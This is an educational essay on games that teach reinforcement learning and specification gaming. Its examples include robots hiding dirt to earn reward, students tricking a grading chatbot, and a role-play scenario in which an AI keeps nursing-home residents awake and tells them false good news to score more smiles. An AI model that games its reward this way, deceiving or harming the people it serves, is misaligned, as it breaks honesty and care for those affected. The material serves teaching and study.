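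The difference matters when players try to fix a mistake. A pupil who adds a line about waffles to Bob's instructions usually doesn't make the other lines worse. But when the developers replaced the reward for clean-looking dishes with a reward for washing, the robot went from hiding dirt to making more of it, and the owner's result fell from 7 to 5. A team that tests the new reward only against the old exploit would miss this.

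A failed reward function can also be harder to notice than failed instructions. Everyone can tell when Bob's instructions fail, because your mother walks into the bedroom. When the first reward function fails, the score rises from 8.5 to 10, so a developer who watches only the score will think the robot has improved.

Mallory, like the malicious genie, will use any gap that does damage, whereas a robot that optimises its score will use only gaps that raise it. The Barcelona game is closer to *Defend the Room* in this respect than it first appears, because its robot players were told to find an exploit whether or not it raised their score. A teacher can fix this by giving the robot's side the scoring rule and telling it to earn as many points as possible, with honest washing allowed. Once the rule includes the full penalty for dirtying dishes, a team that knows only the tricks in the table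 would earn the most by washing the three dishes and stopping.

In the university assignment *Hack Your Grade*, the defender is a chatbot instructed not to give out A's. Brinnae Bent, who teaches the course, explains in OpenAI's *The assignment was to hack the grader* that students must persuade, trick or exploit the chatbot into giving them the grade they want. Her aims include teaching AI literacy and the habits of thought used in cybersecurity. Like Bob, the chatbot has to keep a fixed rule that the other side wants broken, while the students try to maximise a score.

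### Half the game, in courses and workshops

Teaching materials more often include one side of this game than both. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which covers CoastRunners, asks students how a different design might have avoided the exploit and offers one answer, which is to reward finishing the race directly. No one then takes the boat's role and tries to exploit the new reward. A student in that role could at least point out that an untrained boat steering at random may hardly ever reach the finish, so it would have little to learn from. Reward shaping is meant to ease this difficulty.

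Embedded EthiCS (2023), a Harvard programme that brings philosophers into computing courses, had students discuss the ethics of a reward function for a ride-share app's pricing algorithm, then apply John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. The session has designers but no exploiter, although a second group could easily play the algorithm. In Straight's *Activity 3* (2025), children in kindergarten to grade 2 write rules for a classroom robot called Sparky, including what it should do by itself and when it should ask first. Asking first resembles Bob's failsafe because it covers cases that nobody thought to list.

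Courses on AI safety come closer to this kind of game. BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* (2024), for an online course on AI alignment, has a session on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. Students take a known problem, such as answers that only look correct, and spend seven minutes guessing its cause. They compare explanations with a partner, then switch partners and spend seven more minutes on possible remedies. They then try to make a real chatbot show the problem, but they do not attack the remedies. In the next session, on ways for people to supervise AI systems, students work in pairs and ask why each other's ideas might not work, but they do not revise the ideas and attack them again.

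Some AI safety researchers use the full alternation between building and breaking on harder material. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities or better. The player proposes a way to make such a system safe, looks for a way to break the proposal, and repeats. A breaker who gets stuck can imagine a person who makes ten copies of himself, thinks ten times as fast and writes code with superhuman accuracy. This hint might have helped the groups in Barcelona, who also ran short of attacks. A later note in the post mentions similar exercises by the researchers Abram Demski and John Wentworth. However, the builder writes a whole safety plan, which is much harder to score than a reward for washing dishes, and a newcomer would struggle to tell a good attack from a bad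 one.

In all these games people search for the exploits, whereas a robot in the program would supply the exploit in software such as Manifund's *Project B2-Boop*, a proposed phone game.

### What repeated patching teaches

Several rounds of attack and repair can teach players things that a single example can't. Someone who hears the story of the boat in the lagoon can still believe they would have written a better reward. That is harder to believe after writing a reward, seeing it fail, and then seeing the repair fail too. Players also learn that their repairs tend to rely on a new measurement, as the penalty for dirtying relied on a sensor that could detect the robot making a mess.

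But the same rounds can leave players thinking that enough patches will always work. *Defend the Room* encourages this a little, since Panoriñgan promises a "hack-proof narrative" at the end and the largest prize goes to instructions that survive every attack. In a classroom, the attacks usually stop because the attackers run out of time or ideas. If six groups mostly repeat one another's exploits, a seventh group finding none is very little evidence that the reward is safe.

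*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that even when an agent cannot observe everything relevant, there is always some reward function over its actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. However, that function often involves long-term dependencies too complicated for anyone to use in practice. A perfect patch to the reward may therefore exist even if no designer can write it down.

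Some patches do help, however. In the dish example, the first amendment made the owner worse off, but the penalty for dirtying raised his result from 5 to 8.5, provided that the robot could not smear dishes unseen. MIT's *Week 2*, the outline for a student course session on misspecified rewards, sensibly says that better proxies help "without fully solving the problem".

Another limitation of the Barcelona rules is that they let the developers change only the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which usually call for a new reward, from loosely constrained environments, which usually call for changes to the environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The developers could have kept their first reward function and bought a rack that holds each dish upright between two cameras. The robot could then no longer hide dirt by turning dishes over, and the developers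 would not have needed the reward for washing that led to the cobra effect. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, objects that treating reward hacking purely as a specification problem yields little advice beyond "just make your rewards better", and argues that the way training unfolds matters too. A tabletop game could hardly show the effect of training, but it could let the developers use a turn to add a camera, a rack or an inspection by the owner.

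Changing the rules during play can also do harm. In the cobra story, the snakes got loose because the authorities ended the bounty. If the developers end the reward after the robot has smeared all seven clean dishes but before it starts washing, the owner has ten dirty dishes instead of three.

Players may wrongly conclude that patching is hopeless if the game ends after an exploit, or that the problem is solved if it ends after a repair. A teacher with two tables could stop one after an exploit and the other after a repair, ask both whether they would now leave the robot alone in the kitchen, and let them compare answers.

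## Games in which players learn from a score they do not understand

Unlike both sides in the dish-washing game, a reinforcement learning program usually cannot read its reward function, so it must learn from the points alone. Several classroom games hide the scoring rule from players to put them in the same position. *Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026) borrows a comparison from the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who liken reinforcement learning to playing a game with unknown rules until, after a hundred moves or so, the referee announces that you have lost. The games teach how an agent learns from a reward, which is the process that produced the boat's behavior in CoastRunners. They do not address specification gaming directly, because their scores mostly reward what their makers wanted.

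### Clapping for points

Stone's *Reinforcement Learning*, the opening slides of a course at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a game in which a whole class acts as one agent. The students can wave, stand or clap, and after each action they see a colour and a number of points. They don't know that their actions move them around a four-by-three grid with rewards from −3 to +10. Afterwards they have to describe their *policy*, their way of choosing actions, and guess what the hidden world looks like.

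*Humans VS. Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 90-minute high school lesson plan from the UT Environmental Science Institute, uses a similar board game and follows it with a clip from a talk by Stone. The institute's *Humans vs. AI Game Activity* gives the rules. Each group of four or five chooses a moderator, who sits behind a screen with a key that nobody else may see. The players have a blank board with one counter on it and a score sheet with another. They take turns to clap, wave, stand or snap their fingers. The moderator looks up each action in the key and moves both counters, but may not give any hints. An action can gain points, lose them or change nothing, depending on where the counter is. The players take notes, discuss what the pattern might be, and try to collect the most points in ten minutes. They then look for the best result in five moves, in four and in three.

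The best plan can depend on the limit on moves. *Linking Learning Fundamental Reinforcement Learning Concepts with Being Physically Active* (Annaluru, Julien and Payton, 2023) presents a game for primary-school sports lessons in which pupils are spies who move between stations. In the paper's sample, a spin at the first station earns 1 point and a leap there loses 3, but a spin at the second station earns 10. If only a leap takes a pupil from the first station to the second, a pupil at the first station with one move left should spin. With two moves left, she can leap and then spin for a total of 7 points, while two spins at the first station would earn her only 2. A pupil who always chooses the move that scores more immediately stays at the first station and never earns the 10 points.

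An agent that does not understand its score has to use some moves to learn which actions earn reward and the rest to collect that reward. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The University of Oxford's *Treasure Hunt on a Desert Island*, in which children aged 5 to 13 have a limited number of actions to work out where coins are, is entirely about this trade-off.

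At the end of "Humans vs. AI", the teacher may tell the class that they have found the *optimal policy*, the one that gets the most reward, and "that is exactly how AI works". Nobody asks whether the points rewarded anything worth doing, and the question would make little sense here, because clapping on one square and waving on the next has no purpose apart from the score. The key's author sets the goal, the players pursue it and the moderator keeps score, but none of them has any further aim. Stone's slides briefly raise the issue that the game leaves out. They describe the appeal of reinforcement learning as programming by just specifying goals, and add that in practice somebody has to pick the reward.

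### The five stages of Jumpy

*Jumpy*, made by researchers in Karlsruhe and Vienna, runs on a screen, but it belongs with the table games because pupils act as the agent and discuss each stage in class. Two pupils share a keyboard, and each steers a cup of hot chocolate towards a flag across platforms scattered with marshmallows. The cups move sideways in fixed steps, which makes runs easy to repeat and gives pupils who play a lot of video games only a small advantage.

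In the first stage, Exploration, the pupils learn only which keys to press. They see one counter for moves and another for points. The left-hand player earns 10 points for a white marshmallow and 5 for a pink one, and the right-hand player earns the reverse. A marshmallow disappears once a player collects it.

The second stage, Reward, replaces the two counters with a single shared score. The score also drops by 1 for every move, so a 10-point marshmallow that takes three extra moves adds 7, and a 5-point one that takes five extra moves adds nothing. The run ends when either player reaches the flag. The pupils decide which of their runs were good, work out how the score is calculated, and infer the aim of the game from it.

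In Strategy, the third stage, the pair agree on a plan before each run and then play without talking. The screen shows the path and score of their last or best run, so they can change a few steps and compare. Their plans tend to be specific to the level, such as "I walk here, then you jump there." The fourth stage, Adaptation, adds six levels where such plans no longer work. Vielsack and colleagues expect pupils to form more general rules, such as taking a marshmallow of the other colour only if it is less than five moves away, which is what the scoring implies. In the final stage, Testing, the pupils play all the levels in random order without talking.

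Adaptation also comes close to goal misgeneralisation. A pupil who has learned to head for the highest platform, because the 10-point marshmallows were always there, may climb to an empty platform on a new level and lose points.

Pupils are a rough stand-in for a program. Vielsack and colleagues concede that pupils rethink a whole plan at once instead of adjusting it bit by bit, and suggest that the class discuss this difference. Most pupils also know what a flag means in this kind of game before they earn any points.

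The second stage contains the idea closest to reward misspecification. Vielsack and colleagues point out that whoever defines the reward function decides what counts as good. A pupil might prefer to race her partner, or run straight to the flag and ignore the marshmallows, but she would get a poor score. This is an important lesson for an 11-year-old, and in a controlled evaluation pupils reported knowing the term "reward function" better afterwards. But the pupils infer the aim from the score, so they cannot check the score against anything else. If the score rewarded the wrong thing, they would infer the wrong aim and believe they had understood the game.

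Players of *Jumpy* cannot change the reward. Vielsack and colleagues contrast the game with other teaching tools in which pupils change the reward function and see how that affects what the program learns. They chose fixed settings on purpose, because a program in training cannot change its reward.

### Matchboxes, beads and sweets

In an older kind of game, pupils train the agent instead of acting as the agent. Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, describes MENACE, a machine for noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from 300 matchboxes. Each box shows a position and contains beads, with a colour for each possible move. To make the machine's move, the operator shakes the box for the current position and plays the move matching the bead that rolls into the corner. The box stays open until the game ends. If the machine wins, the operator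 adds three beads to each open box, in the colour drawn from that box. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of that colour, and after a loss, the operator removes the drawn bead.

Suppose the first box holds four beads in each of three colours, so each opening has a 4 in 12, or 33 per cent, chance of being chosen. After one win with the corner opening, the box has seven corner beads out of 15, so the chance of choosing the corner again is 47 per cent. After a draw it would be 5 in 13, or 38 per cent, and after a loss 3 in 11, or 27 per cent. The machine learns only through these changes to its beads. Michie played 220 games against it over two days and withdrew after losing eight out of ten.

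Gardner invented Hexapawn, which needs only 24 boxes, because few readers would want to fill 300. Each side has three pawns on a three-by-three board. A pawn moves one square forward or captures diagonally, and a player wins by reaching the far row, capturing every enemy pawn or leaving the opponent without a move. The machine moves second, and each box starts with one bead for each legal move. When the machine loses, the operator removes only the bead for its last move. If a box is empty, every move from that position has led to defeat, so the machine resigns and the operator removes the bead for its previous move. Repeated losses can therefore eliminate earlier bad moves as well as final ones. Gardner's example machine lost 11 of its first 36 games and played perfectly after that.

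Teachers still use the box-and-bead machine. In *The Sweet Learning Computer*, Curzon and McOwan replace the boxes with cups and the beads with sweets, and the class eats the sweet for the losing move. Biolab's *Game playing and reinforcement learning* includes a similar candy computer to raise the question of when something counts as intelligent. An advantage of these machines is that pupils who have played the genie can see reward and punishment improve the behaviour of something that has neither an understanding of the game nor any ill will.

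Gardner also comes closer than most of his successors to addressing the problem of choosing a reward. He punished the machine for losing but did not reward it for winning, because he wanted it to reach perfect play quickly. If the goal were to win as many games as possible out of, say, 25, he thought it might be better to add beads after a win as well. The machine would eliminate its bad moves more slowly but would be less likely to make them. He suggested building two machines with different reward schemes and playing them against each other. A class that did this would learn that a reward scheme can suit one goal better than another, although both machines would still be trained to win.

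A classroom version by DiscoverE, an organisation that publishes engineering activities, has an apparently accidental loophole. It asks pupils to train a machine to beat them every time, and after 15 minutes the teacher checks whether any of them are consistently losing. A pupil can often lose from the first game by playing badly on purpose. The machine then keeps all its beads and learns nothing, but still passes the check. Losing on purpose is more tempting because honest training is slow. A pair would have to finish a game every 25 seconds to fit Gardner's 36 games into 15 minutes. A teacher who notices a pupil doing this can use it as an example of specification gaming, with the pupil as the agent.

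*Using Matchboxes to Teach the Basics of Machine Learning* (Marx, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2022) examines the advantages and limits of the approach and raises the question of alternatives. Its subtitle refers to "(possible) misconceptions", a sensible caution because only a test can show whether pupils actually have them. Two seem likely. Because each matchbox covers one position, pupils may think that a machine can't apply what it learns in one situation to a similar one, though much of the usefulness of modern programs comes from doing this. Pupils could also easily conclude that more training makes any machine behave better, because training in Hexapawn removes mistakes until only good moves remain. This second misconception matters more for specification gaming, since more training with a misspecified reward can just as well make a machine better at the wrong thing.

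### A maze on the floor and a pack of cards

Reddig, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Unplugged*, used such exercises in a university course on AI with 40 students. In one, Q-Maze, each student plays a learning agent for a single pass through a maze on the floor. Every cell has a face-down sheet with the cell's reward in the middle and, around the edge, an estimate of what each possible move will eventually earn. The estimates start at zero. A student turns over the sheet where she stands and rolls a die to decide whether to move at random or take the move with the highest estimate. She looks at the reward in the new cell, updates the estimate for the move she just made, turns the old sheet back over and carries on.

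Students correct their estimates with the Bellman equation. In its simplest form, the new estimate is the reward just received plus a fraction of the best estimate in the new cell. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the last cell contains 10 points. The first student to enter that cell writes 10 beside the move that took her there. A later student who reaches the cell before it writes 9, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a student who then reaches the cell before that one writes 8.1. The estimates spread back from the prize until they mark a path to it from the start.

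Reddig and colleagues designed Q-Maze partly because students confuse the reward, which comes from the environment, with the agent's own estimate of future reward. This distinction helps explain specification gaming. If the person who laid out the maze had put the 10 points in the wrong cell, the learning process would still work correctly, and the estimates would lead every later student to that cell just as reliably.

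Another of their games, Red and Black Jack, shows how much can depend on one number in a reward function. Its players know the scoring, although Reddig and colleagues suggest hiding it in a future version so that students learn it by playing. The "Hit" deck has two red cards, two black cards and a face card, and the "Stand" deck has one red and one black. A player can keep drawing from the Hit deck, or draw once from the Stand deck and stop. The face card ends the game at −5 points. A player who stops scores 1, 5 or 15 points if their largest set of cards of the same colour has one, two or three cards. A player who draws all four safe cards from the Hit deck gets a jackpot of 30.

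If a player has two red cards and one black, the Hit deck contains one black card and the face card. With a jackpot of 30, another draw is worth (30 − 5) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points on average. If she stops, a red card gives her 15 points and a black one 5, an average of 10, so she should keep drawing. With a jackpot of 20, drawing would be worth only 7.5 and she should stop. The break-even jackpot is 25. Whoever sets the jackpot decides whether a good player is bold or careful, and Reddig and colleagues report that students could explain how to change the game to encourage different behaviour. Their report rests on the teachers' impressions of one class. The students were also choosing between ways of scoring well, and nobody in the exercise had wanted careful play and got bold play instead.

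### A marshmallow that comes back

*Jumpy* may already have a small flaw in its score. Vielsack and colleagues mention no points for reaching the flag. If there are none, a pair who have picked up their last marshmallow lose a point with each step towards the flag and would score higher by standing still. The loss is small, and most pupils probably finish anyway because they assume the flag is the goal. OpenAI made the same observation about people playing CoastRunners.

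A hypothetical change to the rules of *Jumpy* would turn this into an unmistakable failure. Suppose a 10-point marshmallow reappears whenever the player steps away from it. Stepping off and back on takes two moves and collects 10 points, a net gain of 8. A pair who do this for 50 moves complete 25 loops.

| Behaviour | Moves | Points for marshmallows | Score | Reaches the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
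| Collect five 10-point marshmallows and finish | 20 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Step on and off one marshmallow | 50 | 250 | 200 | No |

After four loops (eight moves), the pair have 32 points, more than anyone who finished properly. In the second stage, where pupils infer the aim from the score, they would correctly conclude that the aim is to stay in one place and hop back and forth.

The game becomes a lesson about specification gaming only if somebody wants something other than a high score. Before play, the teacher could write that goal on a card, "Bring the drinks to the flag while they are hot," and seal it in an envelope. When she opens it in the debrief, the pair with 200 points discover that they have delivered nothing. The pupils can then rank their runs again by the goal on the card and see which ones move up or down.

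They could also try to repair the score by adding a bonus for reaching the flag. Suppose a run lasts at most 50 moves and the flag is ten moves from the marshmallow. A pair who loop for 40 moves and then walk to the flag have 160 − 10 = 150 points plus the bonus, so a bonus of 60 beats looping to the end, by 210 to 200. The drinks now arrive, but late and cold, because a pair who finish in 20 moves get only 90. A larger bonus would not help, because the late pair would get it too. Raising the penalty for each move from 1 point to 5 makes the loop earn nothing, but the honest run then scores 50 − 100 = −50, so pupils would do better not to move. The simplest repair is *Jumpy*'s own rule that a collected marshmallow stays gone.

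"Humans vs. AI" would be easier to adapt, since it needs only a new key and a sealed card. The goal on the card could be to get the counter to the far corner as quickly as possible. The key would give 10 points for reaching the corner, five moves from the start, which would end the run. It would also give 1 point for every clap that moves the counter between the starting square and the one behind it. A group with five moves would go to the corner, because clapping could earn at most 5 points, and the key would look like a good one. With 30 moves, the same group would score more by clapping 24 times, which brings the counter back to the start, and then going to the corner. That earns 34 points instead of 10, but the counter arrives 24 moves late.

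## Card games in which players propose a plan and others look for the flaw

In some card games, one player explains an idea, such as a plan to save the world or a defence of a new product, and the others look for flaws. Someone at the table decides who made the better case, because no key can score these arguments, unlike the moves in "Humans vs. AI". Players practise finding flaws in a plan, a skill that anyone who writes a reward function needs. The games address specification gaming directly only when a plan gives an AI system something to maximise, but their own scoring often contains an example of it.

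### Six cards to save the world

Donald Hobson invented the AI Safety Game. People played it at MSFP, a summer programme for AI safety researchers, but then lost the cards and rules. *The AI Safety Game (UPDATED)*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, revived it. The six decks are called Compute, Input-Output, Alignment Data, Politics, Fun and Problem. A player draws one card from each, tries to come up with a plan to save the world using what the cards provide, and explains it. Everyone then argues about whether the plan would work.

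The Magic 100x Multiplier, one of the Compute cards, speeds up any computer as soon as the player legally owns it. Suppose a player holds this card and five others invented for this example: access to hospital records, a million recorded ratings of how kind an act was, a friendly health minister, no need for sleep, and a rival laboratory that will finish its own AI in a year. She proposes to train an AI to maximise the kindness ratings its acts would get, and to let it run the hospitals. Another player objects that the AI might comfort patients it could have cured, because comforting looks kinder. They are now arguing about specification gaming, with the ratings as the proxy objective. A different plan, such as getting the minister elected president, would have led to an argument about politics instead.

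The post offers several optional rules. In one, the winner is the first player with a plan that has at least a 50 per cent chance of working, although the post's author expects the game to go better if it is more cooperative. Groups that want a contest can use a more precise version. Once two players think they have viable plans, both explain them, starting with the player who came up with a plan second. Everybody gets about a minute to argue, and the two players may revise their plans. The group then votes on which plan is more likely to save the world and whether that plan is actually likely to succeed.

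| Verdict of the vote | Points |
|---|---|
| Likely to work, and more likely than the other plan | 3 |
| Likely to work, but less likely than the other plan | 1 |
| Unlikely to work | −1 |

Everyone draws new cards and the game continues for perhaps 45 minutes.

The game has survived in several versions. A LessWrong user found a set of cards in a shared office for people who work on existential risk and copied them out in five decks instead of six, without any rules. The post's author used them to double the number of cards. Matej Plavevski built a free web version, and another reader put up a copy when the site went down. In *Prettified AI Safety Game Cards*, Abram Demski (2022) announced a print-on-demand edition with AI-generated pictures on the backs. A commenter there found that the online version no longer worked.

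### Against the spirit of the game

Under the rules, it is "unsporting" to exploit the fact that you have a power instead of the power itself. For example, a player with the Magic 100x Multiplier may start a cloud computing business and drive every competitor out of the market, but may not convince an international team of scientists that he is God by inviting them to watch a computer speed up the moment he becomes its owner.

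Most of the repairs in the dish-washing game block a particular trick, but this rule also covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, because it states what the cards are for. A similar rule could have helped in the tournament that Eurisko won. It works only if players roughly agree about the purpose and are willing to respect it. They would probably all reject the plan with the scientists, but they might disagree if the owner rents his computers to a physics laboratory and the physicists notice the impossible speed by themselves. The post's author expected people to "try to stretch the interpretation of the cards", so even with the appeal to the spirit of the game, the spreadsheet of cards has a place for rulings and corrections.

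The goal is also loosely defined. When a reader asked whether saving the world meant ending hunger, creating a utopia or something similar, the post's author said yes, mainly by building an AI that shares human aims and letting it do the rest, and added that groups could choose other objectives. If a group does not agree on the goal first, one player may vote on whether a plan prevents extinction while another votes on whether it brings about utopia.

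### What a newcomer could follow

A reader of Demski's post asked whether the game would suit friends who knew little about AI safety or relied too much on jargon. Another replied that introducing the jargon was partly the point, but that players probably needed at least some familiarity, because explaining every card would not be much fun.

Jargon may be a smaller difficulty for newcomers than not knowing enough to find the flaw. A newcomer can easily follow a plan to dominate the cloud computing market and see that governments might object. She has much less to go on when someone claims that a million recorded judgements will teach an AI to be kind. If nobody at the table knows why that might fail, nobody raises the objection about comforting patients and the plan passes. The original players could supply such objections for one another, but in a classroom the teacher would have to supply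 them or remove the cards that depend on them.

The rules compensate for differences in skill, for instance by giving strong players one card fewer or an extra Problem card, but this does not help a beginner judge a plan. A glossary would help a little. *Practising responsibility* (2025) describes a university course on the ethics of language technology in which students made Ethica ex Machina, a fill-in-the-blank card game for young adults. They included a glossary, background on each topic, and a warning that the game was a simplified introduction and not an authority.

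The LessWrong post calls the AI Safety Game "a decent tool for teaching AI safety concepts and thinking skills", based on the experience of the post's author and other enthusiasts, nearly all of whom already cared about the subject.

### AI Audit

AI Audit is a competitive card game from MIT for middle and high school students (Ali, Kumar and Breazeal, 2023). Students play the founders of AI start-ups, starting from products they already know something about. They also act as civilians who accuse one another's businesses of causing harm, such as taking people's jobs or sending too many police to certain neighbourhoods. A founder can argue that the business works in a way that avoids the harm, or play a card with a feature that reduces it.

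The game does not address specification gaming directly. An accusation of over-policing concerns harm to people outside the company, and the product may be doing exactly what its owner wants. But pupils practise asking what a product's objective leaves out, and a teacher could connect this to specification gaming by asking how the patrol software could raise its score without reducing crime if it were rewarded for arrests. It could send officers wherever arrests are easiest.

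Ali and colleagues published the game with resources for teachers and the results of early playtests. *Experimenting with AI Ethics*, a later study presented in Los Angeles in April 2026, classified the kinds of argument twelve pupils used while playing for around 40 minutes. The pupils were seventh and eighth graders, aged about 12 to 14, from a science and technology enrichment programme. In a turn about face filters, they drew on personal experience ("I have anxiety"), books about serial killers, news of objects mistaken for guns, the belief that children will inevitably bully each other online, and companies' terms of service.

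This is good evidence that children of this age can make arguments about the harms of AI without much technical knowledge. It does not show that they got better at judging those harms, because the study classified their arguments and did not test their understanding before and after the game. The pupils had joined an enrichment programme, so other classes might find the game harder.

The study also found that the pupils cited facts, such as the racial make-up of the prison population, but also formed alliances to win and bent the game's rules and objectives. The researchers welcome this, saying it turns the game into "an ethical playground". Ali and colleagues say the game rewards products that are ethically developed or take steps against harm, but an alliance can help a founder's score without making the product any safer.

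### What a vote rewards

In the AI Safety Game, the intended goal is a plan that would save the world. Nobody can test the plan by carrying it out, so the group votes on it, and the vote is a proxy objective. Players score for a plan that persuades the group, whether or not it would work.

Voters may find a sound plan with several careful stages hard to follow, and may prefer a weak plan with a simple, attractive story. If, over many rounds against various opponents, they call the sound plan likely to work 40 per cent of the time and the weak one 80 per cent, and each ranks best in half of those cases, the sound plan averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points a round. The weak plan averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points.

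| Plan | Average score (proxy) | Chance that it would really work (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound but hard to follow | 0.2 | 60% |
| Weak but attractive | 1.4 | 10% |

The figures are invented, but they make the vote a proxy that can be gamed, in the sense Skalse and colleagues define. More generally, if *p* is the chance that voters call a plan likely, and the plan ranks best in half of those cases, its average score is 3*p* − 1. Soundness affects the score only through *p*, so a speech that raises *p* by ten percentage points adds 0.3 points, the same as an improvement to the plan that raises *p* equally.

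A player who expects to convince the table more than a third of the time should therefore announce a plan, even if they privately think it would fail, since staying silent earns nothing. A group might try to discourage bluffing by raising the penalty for a rejected plan from 1 point to 3. The weak plan would still average 1 point, while the sound one would fall to −1, because voters reject the sound plan more often.

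The score is a reasonable guide when voters can tell good plans from bad ones, because a sound plan then gets more votes. Voters at MSFP may have been able to do this, but newcomers are less likely to. The score also depends on who votes. The rules give everyone a vote, so in a group of four, two of the votes come from the people whose plans are competing.

*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues, 2026) describes Diversity Duel, a game with this kind of vote that was tested with 16 girls aged 13 to 18. Two pairs each write a prompt of at most six words to make an image generator produce a diverse picture of, say, construction workers. All four players then vote on which picture is more diverse, so a round ends 2–2 if everyone votes for their own pair's picture.

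The researchers had defined diversity to include people's social backgrounds and sexual orientations, which a picture rarely shows. The girls often used blunt labels, such as "different ethnicity teachers with disability emotions". Solyst and colleagues found that the word limits encouraged superficial thinking about diversity, and that the girls focused on visible categories because the results were images. The vote may well have added to this, since voters could judge only what the images showed.

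Still, they judged the voting very successful because it made the girls discuss the pictures in depth. Before the game, ten of the 16 said that a set of stereotyped sample images was good. Afterwards, five said the same of a second set, but it showed different jobs, so the comparison is less certain. The debate before a vote may teach something even when the vote is a poor measure.

### Other judges

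In What Could Go Wrong?, by Martelaro and Ju, a prompt card names a technology such as autonomous food delivery, and players answer with cards such as "blind user" or "locusts" to suggest how it might fail. *Power and Play* (2024), which reports on games played by three company teams and a group of activists, explains that a "Card Czar" plays no answer in that round and chooses the winning card after the discussion. This keeps players from voting for themselves, but they can still choose cards they think the Czar will find interesting or funny.

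In *AI-Compass*, a game from the German research institute HIIG, players act as AI experts who help citizens with their problems, and the most convincing proposals win. The game includes a warning that some tasks are better solved without AI, but since proposals win by being convincing, a player could in principle win by recommending AI for a task that does not need it. A list of tasks suited to AI, prepared before play, would let the group check its opinion.

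Games with hidden roles have a built-in check on whether a good talker has misled the group. *404 ALIGNMENT NOT FOUND* describes a game that Becerra, Khatri and colleagues designed as students at Stanford University in July 2026. Four to eight players work in an AI laboratory, and one or two of them secretly want it to release a dangerous model. Each round, everyone privately chooses SAFE or TRAIN, which earns personal Credit but raises a shared Doom score. They then discuss the results and vote to fire somebody, whose role is revealed. Some playtesters wanted the role to stay secret, but Becerra and colleagues kept the reveal because otherwise the players would mostly be guessing.

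This game, however, teaches about the incentives on people and firms, not specification gaming. A player who trains for Credit can see the Doom score rise and knows how this affects the other players. The game has no score that is meant to represent the common good but fails to. The designers did run into a problem with a proxy when they tested the game with language models before people played it. The models never complained about how dense the rules were, which was the human players' main complaint.

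### Using the flaw in the score

A teacher can avoid the problem with votes by not counting points. *Playing Bias* (2026), on classroom games about biased image generators, advises instructors to keep scoring "diagnostic rather than competitive", after a pilot with fine-arts students. In the AI Safety Game, the group would argue about a plan until they found its weakest step, and the plan's author could then repair it.

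But a group that never competes for votes misses the chance to notice when it is gaming them. A facilitator who keeps the scoring can ask both presenters to write down privately, before each vote, how likely they think their plan is to work. In the debrief, the players compare these estimates with the points. Someone who wrote 20 per cent and won 3 points can explain how he won them and which doubts he left out of his speech. Even if his estimate was wrong, it shows that he sought votes for a plan he did not believe in. The estimates should earn no points, or players will start writing down whatever number scores best.

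## Role-play in which players act as a misaligned AI

In the AI Safety Game, players argue about what an AI would do with a badly chosen goal. In The Treacherous Turn, a role-playing game, they play the AI, decide what it does next and find out what happens. The game's introductory scenario addresses specification gaming directly, because the players have to raise the AI's score. Two other exercises about advanced AI don't address it directly. In the AI 2027 tabletop exercise, dice determine the AI's values, and in Intelligence Rising, the players act as governments and companies.

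### From a sketch to a rulebook

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development and used to work at OpenAI, came up with the idea for the game. In *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, he described something like Dungeons & Dragons in which the players act as one AI, or as several AIs on the same server. The game master plays everyone else, from the scientists who built the AI to the politicians in Washington. The AI secretly has values of its own and wants to remake the world to suit them.

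Much of the sketch deals with how players can act as something cleverer than they are. Kokotajlo suggested letting them pause the game whenever they liked and talk for as long as they needed, since a fast enough AI could do a year's research in an instant. Each time the AI improved itself, the players would also get a token to undo their last action, as if the AI had foreseen that it would go badly. He thought the players might even face an alignment problem of their own, because some improvements could create a new AI that did not share the old one's aims.

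Kokotajlo mentored a project to develop the idea at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of volunteers work on AI safety. Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, announced the finished game on 22 May 2023. The game's name, The Treacherous Turn, is a term for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns against people. The announcement credits iris holloway as lead game designer, on a team that also had a narrative consultant and two web developers. Its makers describe the game as open-source and "research-supported".

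The players jointly control one AI, so they have to agree on what it does. The four-chapter rulebook has instructions for the players and advice for the game master, and a web tool tracks the AI's upgrades, the passage of time and the dice rolls. Kokotajlo encouraged groups to write their own scenarios based on how they thought such an AI would most likely arise, how its makers would try to keep it safe and how governments would regulate it. Whether the game teaches anything about specification gaming therefore depends on where the AI in the chosen scenario gets its aims.

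### A score for happiness

In "A Game Called Reality", the starter scenario of The Treacherous Turn, an AI that has learned to play games faces an unfamiliar one, the real world. It must maximise its score, which is measured in "expressions of human happiness". The scenario that playtesters tried puts the AI in a nursing home.

Smiles and laughter are usually a fairly good proxy for happiness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the home has 20 residents, its managers want them to be content, and the score rises by 1 whenever a resident smiles or laughs. The players need little more than this scoring rule to turn a pleasant afternoon into something nobody wanted.

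The players will probably begin with music, quizzes and card games, as a good activities organiser would. If each of the 20 residents smiles three times an hour over a 16-hour day, the AI earns 20 × 3 × 16 = 960 points. So far, the AI is earning points by doing what the managers want.

Someone then asks when the AI earns no points. It earns none at night, because people don't smile while they are asleep. If the AI keeps all the residents up for four more hours, it gains another 160 points, even if they are tired and smile only twice an hour. The player who suggests this has noticed that sleep adds nothing to the score, and she needn't have anything against the residents.

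Good news is an obvious candidate for the most reliable way to make people smile. A resident who hears that her son is coming on Sunday will smile whether or not he is coming. Most of the residents would soon stop believing such news, but if ten of them forget it within half an hour, the AI can tell each of them twice an hour for the 20 hours they are now awake, which adds 10 × 2 × 20 = 400 points.

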